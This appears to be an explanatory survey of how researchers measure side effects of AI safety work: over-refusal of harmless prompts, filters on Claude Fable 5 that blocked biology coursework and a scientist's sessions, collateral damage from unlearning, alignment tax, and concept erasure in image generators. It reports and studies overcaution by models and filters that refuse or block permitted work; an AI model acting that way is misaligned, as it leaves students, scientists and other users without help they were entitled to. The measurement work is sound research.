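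How a company chooses the conversations matters as much as the fact that they are real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate set of test conversations based on real use. OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and warns that error rates on it don't represent average use. The set is more like Hard-1K than a random sample, although its material came from users.

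Replaying conversations is easier when the safety intervention is a filter, because nobody needs to generate new replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of a filter that blocks help with computer attacks. Anthropic sampled computer security conversations that people had with two earlier Claude models, and used an AI grader to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those about fixing a known weakness. The new filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Claude Fable 5's filter, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

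This is a good measure of a side effect on work that people actually do. But it depends on the AI grader correctly identifying defensive sessions. It also relies on records of past use, and people may bring harder and more sensitive work to a more capable model.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in its own replays. Its estimates reflect one moment, while the mix of requests and the company's methods of processing them keep changing. Old conversations are also hard to reconstruct faithfully. And because the old model wrote the earlier replies, the test can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had refused an early request.

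Rare refusals are also hard to study with a random sample. If a model needlessly refuses one ordinary request in 2,000, as Llama 2 did when trained on the most safety data, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain about five examples. That may be enough for a rough overall rate, but estimating separate rates for medicine, chemistry and law would require sampling extra requests on those subjects and reweighting the sample afterwards.

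To protect users' privacy, OpenAI removes identifying details from its conversations and Anthropic combines results. Outsiders therefore can't read the prompts, repeat the tests, or check whether supposedly harmless requests were harmless. Some of the requests most likely to be needlessly refused, such as those about illness, drugs or abuse, are also among those people most want to keep private. Removing personal details may also change how a model replies, because the right answer to a question about a drug dose can depend on who is asking and why.

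Published collections avoid these problems because anyone can inspect and rerun them, but they go out of date. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first generation of Google's small Gemma chat model answered only 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Meta's later Llama 3.1 8B answered 87%. By 2026, refusal rates in the curriculum study were at or near zero. If two new training methods both score zero on XSTest, it can no longer show which causes more over-refusal.

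A model may also score low on an old collection because it was trained on similar prompts. FalseReject, for example, is a public set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, made for training models to answer them. A model trained on such prompts may answer others in that style but still refuse a nurse's badly worded question about an overdose. A developer can guard against this by keeping some prompts private and regularly writing new ones, although outsiders can't check a private set.

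### One model with many refusal rates

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how much the source of prompts can matter. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, so it added filters for biology as well as for computer attacks. When a filter fires, most of the company's products switch to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It expected this to disrupt many harmless requests, but considered that better than delaying the release for everyone.

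Anthropic tested this model for over-refusal using harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, covering 16 areas of its rules in seven languages. It ran the prompts with and without the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure that the company also released for over-refusal in users' sessions.

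Outsiders used exam questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the refusal rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned study, used the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects.

| Prompts | Version of Fable 5 | Refused, blocked or diverted |
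|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects | No filters, no system prompt | 0.01% |
| The same prompts | No filters, claude.ai system prompt | 0.59% |
| Users' sessions soon after launch | With filters | Under 5% of sessions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | With filters | 9% |
| 120 MMLU questions in eight subjects | With filters | 36% |
| The 15 of these on high-school biology | With filters | 100% |

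The first two rows describe the model without the filters that caused most of the complaints, so 0.01% is far too low an estimate of a biology student's chance of meeting a refusal. The rows are still useful for measuring the effect of the system prompt, which raised the refusal rate by about 0.6 points. That increase is a side effect of whatever safety instructions the prompt contains, together with its other contents.

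The unsigned study's 36% figure depends on its mix of subjects. The filters blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. They blocked 15 of 15 in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. With more mathematics and less biology, the same method would have given a much lower total. The rates for each subject are more informative, even with only 15 questions each. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model that served as a control, answered all 120 questions, so they weren't unanswerable or obviously dangerous.

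A broad average can almost completely hide a failure of this size. Vals AI, a company that tests models, first let Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then counted the refusals as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this change barely moved Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A question could contribute to that drop only if Fable 5 had refused it and Opus 4.8 had answered it correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the science questions.

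The figure for users' sessions is the closest in the table to a rate in real use, but it averages over all users, including the many who never mention biology. It also counts sessions rather than requests. A session of fifty requests counts toward the 5% even if only one was blocked, so the share of requests affected could be much lower.

Specialists had a very different experience. In the news article *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, said that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". This is one person's bug report and the cause is unclear, but it suggests that something other than the wording of a request can set off a filter. If so, a test that sends "hello" from a fresh account could miss the problem.

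On August 7, Anthropic announced a new version of the biology filter that, in its testing, reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Ordinary users should now find it much easier to ask about symptoms, lab results or homework. But requests involving virology, toxicology or molecule design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist could therefore see almost no improvement despite the 85% average reduction.

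The company's definition of a false positive also matters. Anthropic uses the term for cases where a filter fires on content it isn't supposed to cover. The filter is supposed to cover virology research, because the same knowledge could help an attacker, so blocking a scientist working on a vaccine counts as correct. This may help explain how Anthropic could list biology in September among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates while professional biologists still couldn't use the model for their research.

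Anthropic may be right that the risk justifies the block. But the scientist has still lost access for a harmless purpose, and a study of side effects should count that loss even if the company intends it. The study should at least specify whether "harmless" refers to the purpose of the person asking or to the categories that the company allows. A collection based on the company's categories will leave out requests that have a harmless purpose but fall outside those categories.

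### Why a list of alarming words may not carry over

Developers without access to real conversations could try to find the words that trigger refusals and write test prompts around them. Individual words do affect refusals. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts from Hard-1K that a model had refused and replaced one carefully chosen word in each with a less alarming synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across eight open models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the drop wasn't just a result of editing the prompt or asking again.

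Some of that drop came from changes in meaning. Zhang and colleagues had two AI judges check whether each edited prompt still made the same request as the original. One accepted only 61% of the edits and the other accepted 79%. Among the edits that both accepted, the drop was 2 to 16 points, which is still large for a one-word change. Two teams could therefore write the same harmless requests in slightly different vocabulary and report noticeably different rates of over-refusal.

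The researchers then ranked words by how strongly they push a model towards refusing. They identified a pattern in the model's internal state that goes with refusing, added a word to the end of a prompt, and measured how far the state moved towards that pattern. They did this for 71,583 words with Qwen3.5-4B and averaged the results over a set of prompts. Counting refusals instead would have taken far too many replies.

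They ranked the words once with 48 prompts from Hard-1K that the model tended to refuse, and once with the 40 everyday prompts that it almost always answered. Each ranking was very stable. When they split the Hard-1K prompts into two halves and ranked the words separately with each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The same test with the everyday prompts gave 0.93. But the correlation between the Hard-1K ranking and the everyday ranking was only 0.32.

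| Word | Rank with Hard-1K prompts | Rank with everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| hack | 99 | 49 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

*Percentile of each word for Qwen3.5-4B, from Zhang and colleagues. A rank of 99 means that the word pushes the model towards refusing more than 99% of words do.*

A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose that the effect of word $w$, when someone adds it to prompt $p$ from source $s$, has three parts:

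$$y_{wsp} = a_w + b_{ws} + e_{wsp}$$

Here $a_w$ is the effect that the word has everywhere, $b_{ws}$ is an extra effect that it has only in prompts from that source, and $e_{wsp}$ is specific to the individual prompt. Averaging over many prompts from one source shrinks $e_{wsp}$ towards zero but leaves $b_{ws}$ unchanged, because $b_{ws}$ is the same in every prompt from that source.

Two halves of one source share both $a_w$ and $b_{ws}$, so their rankings will agree closely once each half has enough prompts. Two different sources share only $a_w$, so if the source-specific part is large, their rankings will disagree however many prompts each contains. With the figures above, the standard correction for random error raises the correlation between the two sources only from 0.32 to about 0.33. In this simple model, about a third of the stable differences between words would be general, and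 the rest would be specific to the source.

The experiment can't show whether the prompts' subject matter or their length was responsible, because the two sets differed in both. The Hard-1K prompts were about sensitive subjects and averaged 19 words, while the everyday prompts contained nothing alarming and were 90 to 170 words long. A word like "hack" may seem more threatening at the end of a short, suspicious-sounding question than at the end of a long one about something ordinary.

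Neither ranking is simply better than the other. Zhang and colleagues tested both on new prompts, some harmless and some harmful, that the model refused about half the time. The correlation between a word's rank and its effect on refusals was 0.92 for the Hard-1K ranking and 0.55 for the everyday one. Words such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton" ranked high only with everyday prompts, and adding them to the new prompts made no difference. But these borderline prompts are much more like Hard-1K than like everyday requests, so the test favoured the Hard-1K ranking.

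Expert judgement only partly predicted the strongest words. Before making the rankings, the researchers compiled a list of 99 harm-related words from existing classifications of dangerous requests. None of the ten strongest words in the everyday ranking was on it. Those ten were mostly sexual terms and slurs, and adding them to 20 new everyday prompts raised refusals by 37 points compared with neutral words. In the Hard-1K ranking, the list included one of the ten strongest words, and all 99 of its words ranked above the 84th percentile. A test set based on the list would have included many words that raise refusals but missed most of the strongest ones.

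The rankings also differed between models. The other seven models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. So prompts written around one model's most troublesome words may make it look worse than another model with different weaknesses. All eight models were fairly small and all the prompts were in English, so the rankings could differ more or less for the largest systems or in other languages.

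The same reasoning applies to whole prompts, since part of the average effect of safety training on Hard-1K may be specific to Hard-1K. A team that can run a thousand prompts will learn more about how well its result generalizes by taking five hundred from each of two very different sources and reporting the results separately. If the two effects are as far apart as Meta's 0.04 and 12 points, their average would describe neither ordinary use nor the borderline cases.

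## Testing knowledge near to and far from the target in language models

With unlearning, as with refusals, the side effects that researchers find depend on where their prompts come from. The most important factor is how close each prompt is to the knowledge that the developer removed. An early example involved Harry Potter.

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a small Llama 2 chat model forget J.K. Rowling's novels. They replaced distinctive terms in text about the books with generic ones and trained the model on the result. Afterwards, the model's output described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and gave his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. Its performance on general tests fell only slightly.

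The main measure of forgetting was a score called Familiarity. The model continues passages related to the books, and GPT-4 judges how correct each continuation is and how closely it relates to the books' fictional world. The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original model's score.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight more tests on the same model, one of them for side effects. Eldan and Russinovich had checked general knowledge but not closely related subjects, so Lynch and colleagues wrote passages on several related subjects and scored the model's continuations in the same way. Familiarity dropped noticeably for some subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. Both teams could be right, because a general test covers very little English mythology and could miss the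 drop.

The drop on English mythology may mean that the model had become vaguer, not that it had forgotten the myths. A continuation scores well only if it uses the right names and terms, and Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to replace such terms with generic ones. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions about Harry Potter instead, the unlearned model did about as well as the original. Trivia questions about mythology would help distinguish the two explanations.

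### Why nearby knowledge is at risk

In a language model, the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) help produce text on many subjects, so changing them to remove knowledge of one subject can affect others.

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe as ordinary training in reverse. Training normally makes a text more likely to come out of the model, and gradient ascent makes the *forget set*, the material to remove, less likely. Used alone it can badly damage a model, so many methods add a *retain set* of material to keep, and minimize a combined score:

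$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is low when it still does well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The $\mathcal{L}_r$ term protects the retain set, and probably text that resembles it, but the formula does not directly protect anything else.

One remedy is to fill the retain set with harmless text on neighbouring subjects, but this can teach the model what it was supposed to forget. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran into this problem when removing knowledge useful for biological and computer attacks. They had collected harmless text about biology and computing for their retain sets, but used general Wikipedia text instead because their method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Basic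 virology was therefore much closer to the material they were removing than to the material they were protecting.

The retain set is also a poor source of probe prompts. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested a method that used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as its retain set. After unlearning, the model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 56.0% to 60.7%, but its average answer quality on harmless questions built from keywords in the forget set fell from 7.3 to 3.5 out of 10.

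### Setting up the bands

Researchers can sort their probe prompts into bands by distance from the target, and report the effect in each. For a model that should no longer know how to make biological weapons, the bands might look like this:

| Band | Example prompts |
|---|---|
| Same topic | Harmless virology, such as how vaccines work |
| Same field | Genetics, cell biology or ecology |
| Distant field | Contract law or Roman history |
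| General ability | Solving a maths problem, following instructions, holding a conversation |

Researchers also need to test the target itself, to check that the unlearning worked, but a loss there is intended.

The target is hardest to separate from the knowledge closest to it. Ko and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from keywords in the biology papers that served as a forget set. They discarded badly formed questions and any whose answer had support in those papers. Only 105 questions remained, probably because the papers contained a lot of harmless biology. A developer who wanted to remove only their dangerous parts would have kept many more of the questions and counted wrong answers to them as side effects.

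Even on the 105 questions that survived, the damage was large. The method was RMU, a successor to Li and colleagues' method, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. The share of answers with the lowest possible quality score rose from zero to 45.7%, while accuracy on MMLU slipped from 58.5% to 57.4%. (The study's best-known figure, a failure rate of 98.7%, comes from prompts that an automated search had picked because the model failed on them, so it isn't a rate for any band.)

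Subject labels are the easiest way to assign prompts to bands. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of computer attacks, then used about 2,000 questions to test knowledge of ordinary computer science separately from MMLU. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) also has a separate test for harmless neighbouring knowledge.

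Subject labels can miss prompts that share only words with the target. If the forget set contains instructions for mixing two chemicals to make a bomb, Ko and colleagues' procedure might produce a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. The question is far from the target by subject, but the model could still get worse at answering it because of the shared word. A third option is to have a program group texts by similarity of meaning. The three approaches will sometimes put the same prompt in different bands, so a study should specify which one it used.

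### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, grouped Wikipedia passages by meaning into ten subjects. From each subject they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, making 100 sets in all, and unlearned each set separately. They did this with two small open models and three unlearning methods. They then compared the damage across the forget set, other passages on the same subject, and passages on the other nine subjects.

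The researchers mainly measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word of a text. They divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. After unlearning with gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B had an average ratio of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same subject and 2.42 on other subjects. The three ratios ranked in the same order for every combination of model and method.

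The size of the damage depended heavily on the method. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which is a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and a third method called UNDIAL had average ratios between 1.05 and 1.65 even on the forget sets. Su and colleagues attribute the greater damage from gradient ascent to its lack of a retain set. A developer using a gentler method should expect a ratio below 2.42 in distant fields.

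A model can become worse at predicting a passage and still know the facts in it, so Su and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice quiz after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget sets, 3.6 points on the same subject, and 2.9 points on other subjects. This is good evidence that the damage reached beyond the target, but weaker evidence that the same subject was affected more than other subjects, because chance could explain the difference between 3.6 and 2.9.

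A small loss in distant fields can matter more than a larger one nearby. Suppose that 5% of a model's use concerns the same subject as the forget set and 95% concerns other subjects. With the losses from the quiz, the average loss over use is

$$0.05 \times 3.6 + 0.95 \times 2.9 \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

and 2.8 of those points come from the distant subjects. Testing only the neighbourhood would miss almost all of this loss.

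The damage also varied with the choice of forget set. Removing some subjects caused wider damage than removing others, and some subjects were more easily damaged when another was removed. Su and colleagues report a 2.15-fold spread across the 100 forget sets, but this may be a mistake, since 2.15 is also the ratio of the 5.20 and 2.42 above. The forget sets also come from only ten subjects, so they provide limited evidence about subjects in general.

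This variation means that a test of one forget set may be a poor guide to the next. Su and colleagues therefore tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. Their target was the share of the damage that leaks from the forget set to some other set of passages:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the other passages})}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})}$$

A value of 0 means no degradation on the other passages, and 1 means as much degradation as on the forget set. For the gradient-ascent averages above, $\rho$ is about 0.8 for the same subject and 0.5 for other subjects.

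They fitted three kinds of statistical model to features such as how similar the two sets were in meaning, vocabulary and length. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the best model explained 82% of the variation in $\rho$ on subjects left out of the fitting. On one further subject, held back until the end, the best model explained 71%. A team could use such predictions to find passages that need testing, but those passages would be a stress test, like Hard-1K, rather than a sample of ordinary use.

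### Facts that appear on both sides

Two facts can be equally close to the target in subject but differ in their risk of being lost. For example, a newspaper might ask a developer to remove one of its articles about an earthquake that other sources in the training data also report. The model should lose the article's wording and any facts found only there, but keep the facts that also appear in other sources.

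Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to test this. They invented 120 professors, gave each of them 20 facts, such as a birthplace and a favourite theorem, and wrote five documents about them in different styles. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 who appear nowhere else. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on all five documents and then used nine unlearning methods to remove one of them.

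A perfect method would leave the model as if it had trained on only the other four documents, so the researchers trained such a model for comparison. They scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. Relative to the comparison model, scores on the 60 shared professors fell by 25% to 66%, depending on the method. Scores on professors found only in the other four documents fell by 18% to 40%. The average on six general tests, including MMLU, fell by only 1% to 12%.

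All the invented professors belong to the same subject, but eight of the nine methods damaged knowledge of the shared ones more than knowledge of the others, and the ninth damaged both about equally. A fact was at greater risk if it appeared in the forget set, even though four retained documents also contained it. Researchers should therefore divide the same-topic band into facts that the forget set mentions and facts that it doesn't.

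The design partly determined the size of these losses. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once the score on professors found only in the retained documents dropped below 70, from a starting point of 88.7, so every method had to do some damage before it stopped. Comparing the groups of professors at that point is still useful, but a developer who stopped earlier would have found smaller losses and less forgetting. General knowledge may also seem better preserved than it is, because a model that knows nothing can still guess some multiple-choice answers, while a wrong answer about a professor may share few words with the right one.

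### When accuracy and parameters disagree

All these tests assess what a model writes. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) also measured how sensitive the model's performance was to each of its parameters, before and after unlearning. They did this separately for three sets of text: the target, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and generic text.

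The sensitivity of parameter $i$ on a set of texts $C$ is

$$\hat{F}_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's prediction error on text $x$. The derivative shows how quickly that error changes when someone nudges the parameter $\theta_i$. Ataee and Triantafillou put these values into one long list, and report how far the list moved during unlearning as a percentage of its original length. If unlearning were precise, the list should move more for the target than for neighbouring text.

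They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, with Li and colleagues' questions on biological and computer attacks as the target. For the accuracy test, the neighbouring material was three MMLU subjects: virology, college biology and computer security. Four of the methods illustrate the range of results:

| Method | Parameter shift, target | Parameter shift, neighbours | Accuracy loss, target | Accuracy loss, neighbours |
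|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

*Results from Ataee and Triantafillou. Accuracy losses are relative to the original accuracy.*

RMU affected the target more than its neighbours in both accuracy and parameter sensitivity, while gradient ascent did the reverse. NPO and DPO seemed selective by accuracy, but their parameter sensitivities shifted at least twice as much for neighbouring text as for the target. Across all 12 methods, selectivity measured by accuracy had almost no correlation with selectivity measured by parameter sensitivity (−0.13).

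Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the parameter measure may be detecting internal changes that have no immediate effect on behaviour, or that the accuracy test may be missing damage that other prompts would reveal. They say that their results don't establish that the parameter measure predicts damage to behaviour, and that there is no established answer about where in a model knowledge is stored. They recommend more testing when the two measures disagree.

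Some of the disagreements may also be noise. For DPO, the accuracy losses on the target and its neighbours differ by only 2.7 points, and the three neighbouring subjects contain about 400 questions. With 12 methods, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a moderate true correlation in either direction. The disagreement is more convincing for NPO, where the accuracy gap is 13 points.

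The pattern also changed with the model and the target. RMU barely altered one larger model, but in another small model it affected neighbouring text at least as much as the target. When the target was knowledge of attacks, NPO's shift was twice as large for neighbouring text as for the target, but when the target was a series of novels, the shift was 13.3% for the target and 0.03% for its neighbours. A method that was precise in a published test may therefore not be precise on a different model or forget set.

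### Losses hidden in an average

MMLU covers 57 subjects, but many studies of unlearning report only its overall score. For example, *ICCU* (2026) uses this score to detect collateral damage, and *EvoMU* (2026) uses it to measure general knowledge after removing knowledge of hazardous biology.

On a test with 57 equally weighted subjects, a drop of 57 points in one subject lowers the overall score by one point. A model could therefore forget nearly everything it knew about one subject, and the change in its average would look like noise.

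Li and colleagues published the subject scores that show this. They used CUT, a method that pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous material towards its activity when it is told that it is a novice. They tested CUT on Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, and Zephyr-7B, a small one.

| MMLU score | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 72.9% | 69.0% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
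| College biology | 88.2% | 81.9% | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| Virology | 56.6% | 27.7% | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| College computer science | 67.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% | 63.0% | 50.0% |

*Accuracy before and after unlearning, from Li and colleagues. Guessing would score 25%.*

Yi-34B lost 3.9 points overall, but 29 points in virology and 38 in computer security. If each subject counted equally, those two losses together would account for only about 1.2 of the 3.9 points. The rest came from smaller losses in other subjects, including 15 points in college computer science.

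Yi-34B lost more points in computer security than in virology, but its virology score started closer to the 25% that guessing would produce. Relative to its original advantage over guessing, it lost more in virology (about 91%) than in computer security (64%). On the exam as a whole, it lost 8% of its advantage over guessing.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that CUT had removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, and called for more precise methods. They also described CUT as maintaining general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science. That description fits Yi-34B much less well than Zephyr-7B, which lost 0.7 points in college biology and 3 in college computer science.

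Separate scores for all 57 MMLU subjects are noisy because each subject has few questions. Computer security has only 100, so a drop of a few points could easily be chance, and some of the 57 subjects will drop that much even if the unlearning did no harm. Choosing the nearby subjects in advance, as Li and colleagues did, avoids picking out the worst result afterwards. Grouping the remaining subjects into same-field and distant-field bands gives each band enough questions for a reasonably precise estimate.

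### The alignment tax

Other kinds of safety training may lack the identifiable target that unlearning has, so it is harder to say which abilities are close to the change. Researchers usually look for a general loss of ability, called the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this tax to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues.

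Researchers disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that "inevitably" occurs, and describes earlier work in which training on human preferences had harmed translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Whether the loss is inevitable needs to be tested, so the definition should not assume it.

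Some of the largest reported losses are in *Safety Tax*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They took s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In one version, each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning. In the other, which came from a collection called SafeChain, the reasoning was long.

| Test | Before safety training | After short refusals | After SafeChain |
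|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Harmful answers to dangerous questions | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

*Results for s1.1-32B, from Huang and colleagues.*

Training on the short refusals lowered the model's scores on the three reasoning tests by an average of 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the ordinary model from which s1.1-32B had been built. A plausible explanation is that 1,000 examples of very brief reasoning taught the model to reason less about everything. Training on SafeChain lowered the scores by only 7 points, but that version gave harmful answers far more often than the one trained on short refusals, so the two drops in score don't correspond to the same amount of safety.

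The size of the measured loss depends on the test, and the test with the largest loss varies with the safety training. MATH500 scores fell the most of any test after training on the short refusals, but the least after SafeChain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its 10-point drop after SafeChain means three fewer right answers. The loss also varies by model. After SafeChain, two other reasoning models lost 1 point and 8 points on GPQA.

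Huang and colleagues point out that their results contradict the original SafeChain study, in which the same kind of training improved reasoning on some tests. Huang's team used only a subset of the SafeChain data, made up of plainly harmful questions, and this may explain part of the conflict.

At the other end, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes its safety tax as minimal. Its method changes the text about AI in a model's early training, and scores fell by an average of 2 to 4 points across the benchmarks. Scores changed little on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The models sometimes did worse on reasoning tests such as PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations. "Minimal" may be a fair description of the average drop, but a developer building a household robot might care more about PIQA.

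IFEval can also be one of the worst affected tests. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a large collection of human preferences about helpfulness. Researchers use the same tests to measure the side effects of this training, though it isn't safety training in the narrow sense. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU, 8.6 on grade-school mathematics and 9.9 on IFEval. A team that relied on MMLU would have reported about a quarter of the loss on IFEval.

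These studies used different models and training, so the gap between "31 points" and "minimal" can't be due to the tests alone. The comparisons within each study are better evidence that the choice of test matters. They also suggest choosing tests by how the training might cause harm. A model trained on brief answers would be tested on problems that need long reasoning, and a model trained on a particular style of reply would be tested on instructions that demand a different style.

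The way researchers combine test results can make a tax appear where none exists. *SAVeR²* counts a fall in reasoning performance as a tax but counts a rise as zero. This is reasonable for a single, precise overall score. But if a team applied the rule to each of many small tests and averaged the results, only chance losses would count, so training that had no effect would appear to reduce reasoning performance.

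Allowing gains to cancel losses has the opposite problem, because the average can hide a large loss on one test. In the preference study, training on a random part of the data lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score across five tests by 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 for the full data. A developer judging by the average would choose the random part. But the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell 7.3 points with the random part and 3.7 with the full data. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the two versions differ by only six right answers, and a developer who cared about programming would need a larger test to choose between them.

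## Choosing comparison classes when a concept is removed from an image generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, with the prompt guiding each step. Stable Diffusion is an open model, and most of this research uses it. One method of concept erasure, ESD, trains the model to steer away from the chosen concept. Another, UCE, recalculates the part of the model that connects words to the image, so the erased word behaves like another word or a blank prompt.

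To check for side effects, researchers usually ask the altered model for pictures of other things, called comparison classes, and have a classifier, a model that labels images, identify each picture. If a model that has lost "church" still draws parachutes that the classifier recognizes, researchers count parachutes as unharmed. As with test questions for language models, there is a question of how closely the comparison classes are related to the removed concept.

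Many researchers take their comparison classes from a ready-made list. For example, *Semantic Surgery* (2025) erases one class at a time from CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten types of everyday objects and animals, and scores the other nine. According to the benchmark paper *EMMA* (2025), most papers that propose an erasure method test only 7 to 20 concepts.

### Thirteen concepts and no second dog

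Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, removed 13 concepts one at a time. Ten were objects or animals, such as a church, a golf ball and an English springer spaniel, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. After each removal, the researchers used the other 12 as comparison classes, with 10 images each.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods. Gradient ascent and STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then trains the model to resist them, interfered most. The classifier recognized only 52.2% of the comparison images after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO. UCE interfered least, at 75.0%, and the other four methods scored between 60.4% and 71.7%. Lu and colleagues give no score for the unedited model on this test, but it scored 78.0% on another test with the same concepts. UCE may therefore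 have lowered the score by only a few points, and gradient ascent by about 26.

This list reveals broad damage well. A golf ball has little in common with a church, so a method that degrades images of both has probably harmed many other concepts too. A 23-point gap between the best and worst methods is also hard to attribute to chance.

But the list can't show much about damage to concepts close to the target. The spaniel is its only dog, so when the spaniel was removed, the nearest comparison class was the tench, a fish. Lu and colleagues suggest that methods like gradient ascent, which seem to destroy a concept instead of steering the model away from it, do more harm to related concepts. That is plausible, but their accuracy figures don't test it, because they come from concepts that Lu and colleagues call unrelated.

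### One erased cat, three answers

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts that deliberately includes neighbours of the concept being removed. In one test, they removed "cat" with Receler, a method that inserts small "eraser" layers into the model.

| Requested picture | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
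| Lynx | 94% | 12% |
| Tiger | 100% | 27% |
| Panther | 84% | 15% |
| Hot-air balloon | 100% | 100% |
| House | 100% | 100% |

*Share of images that a classifier recognized as the requested thing, from Amara and colleagues.*

On the balloon and the house, the side effect is zero. On the three wild cats, average accuracy falls from 93% to 18%, a loss of 75 points. An average over all five classes gives a loss of 45 points. Since the unrelated classes lost nothing, the measured side effect is simply

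$$75 \times s \text{ points}$$

where $s$ is the share of neighbours on the list. With 12 comparison classes and only one neighbour among them, the same damage would show up as a loss of about 6 points.

The 45 points would be right only for someone who wants wild cats in three pictures out of five.

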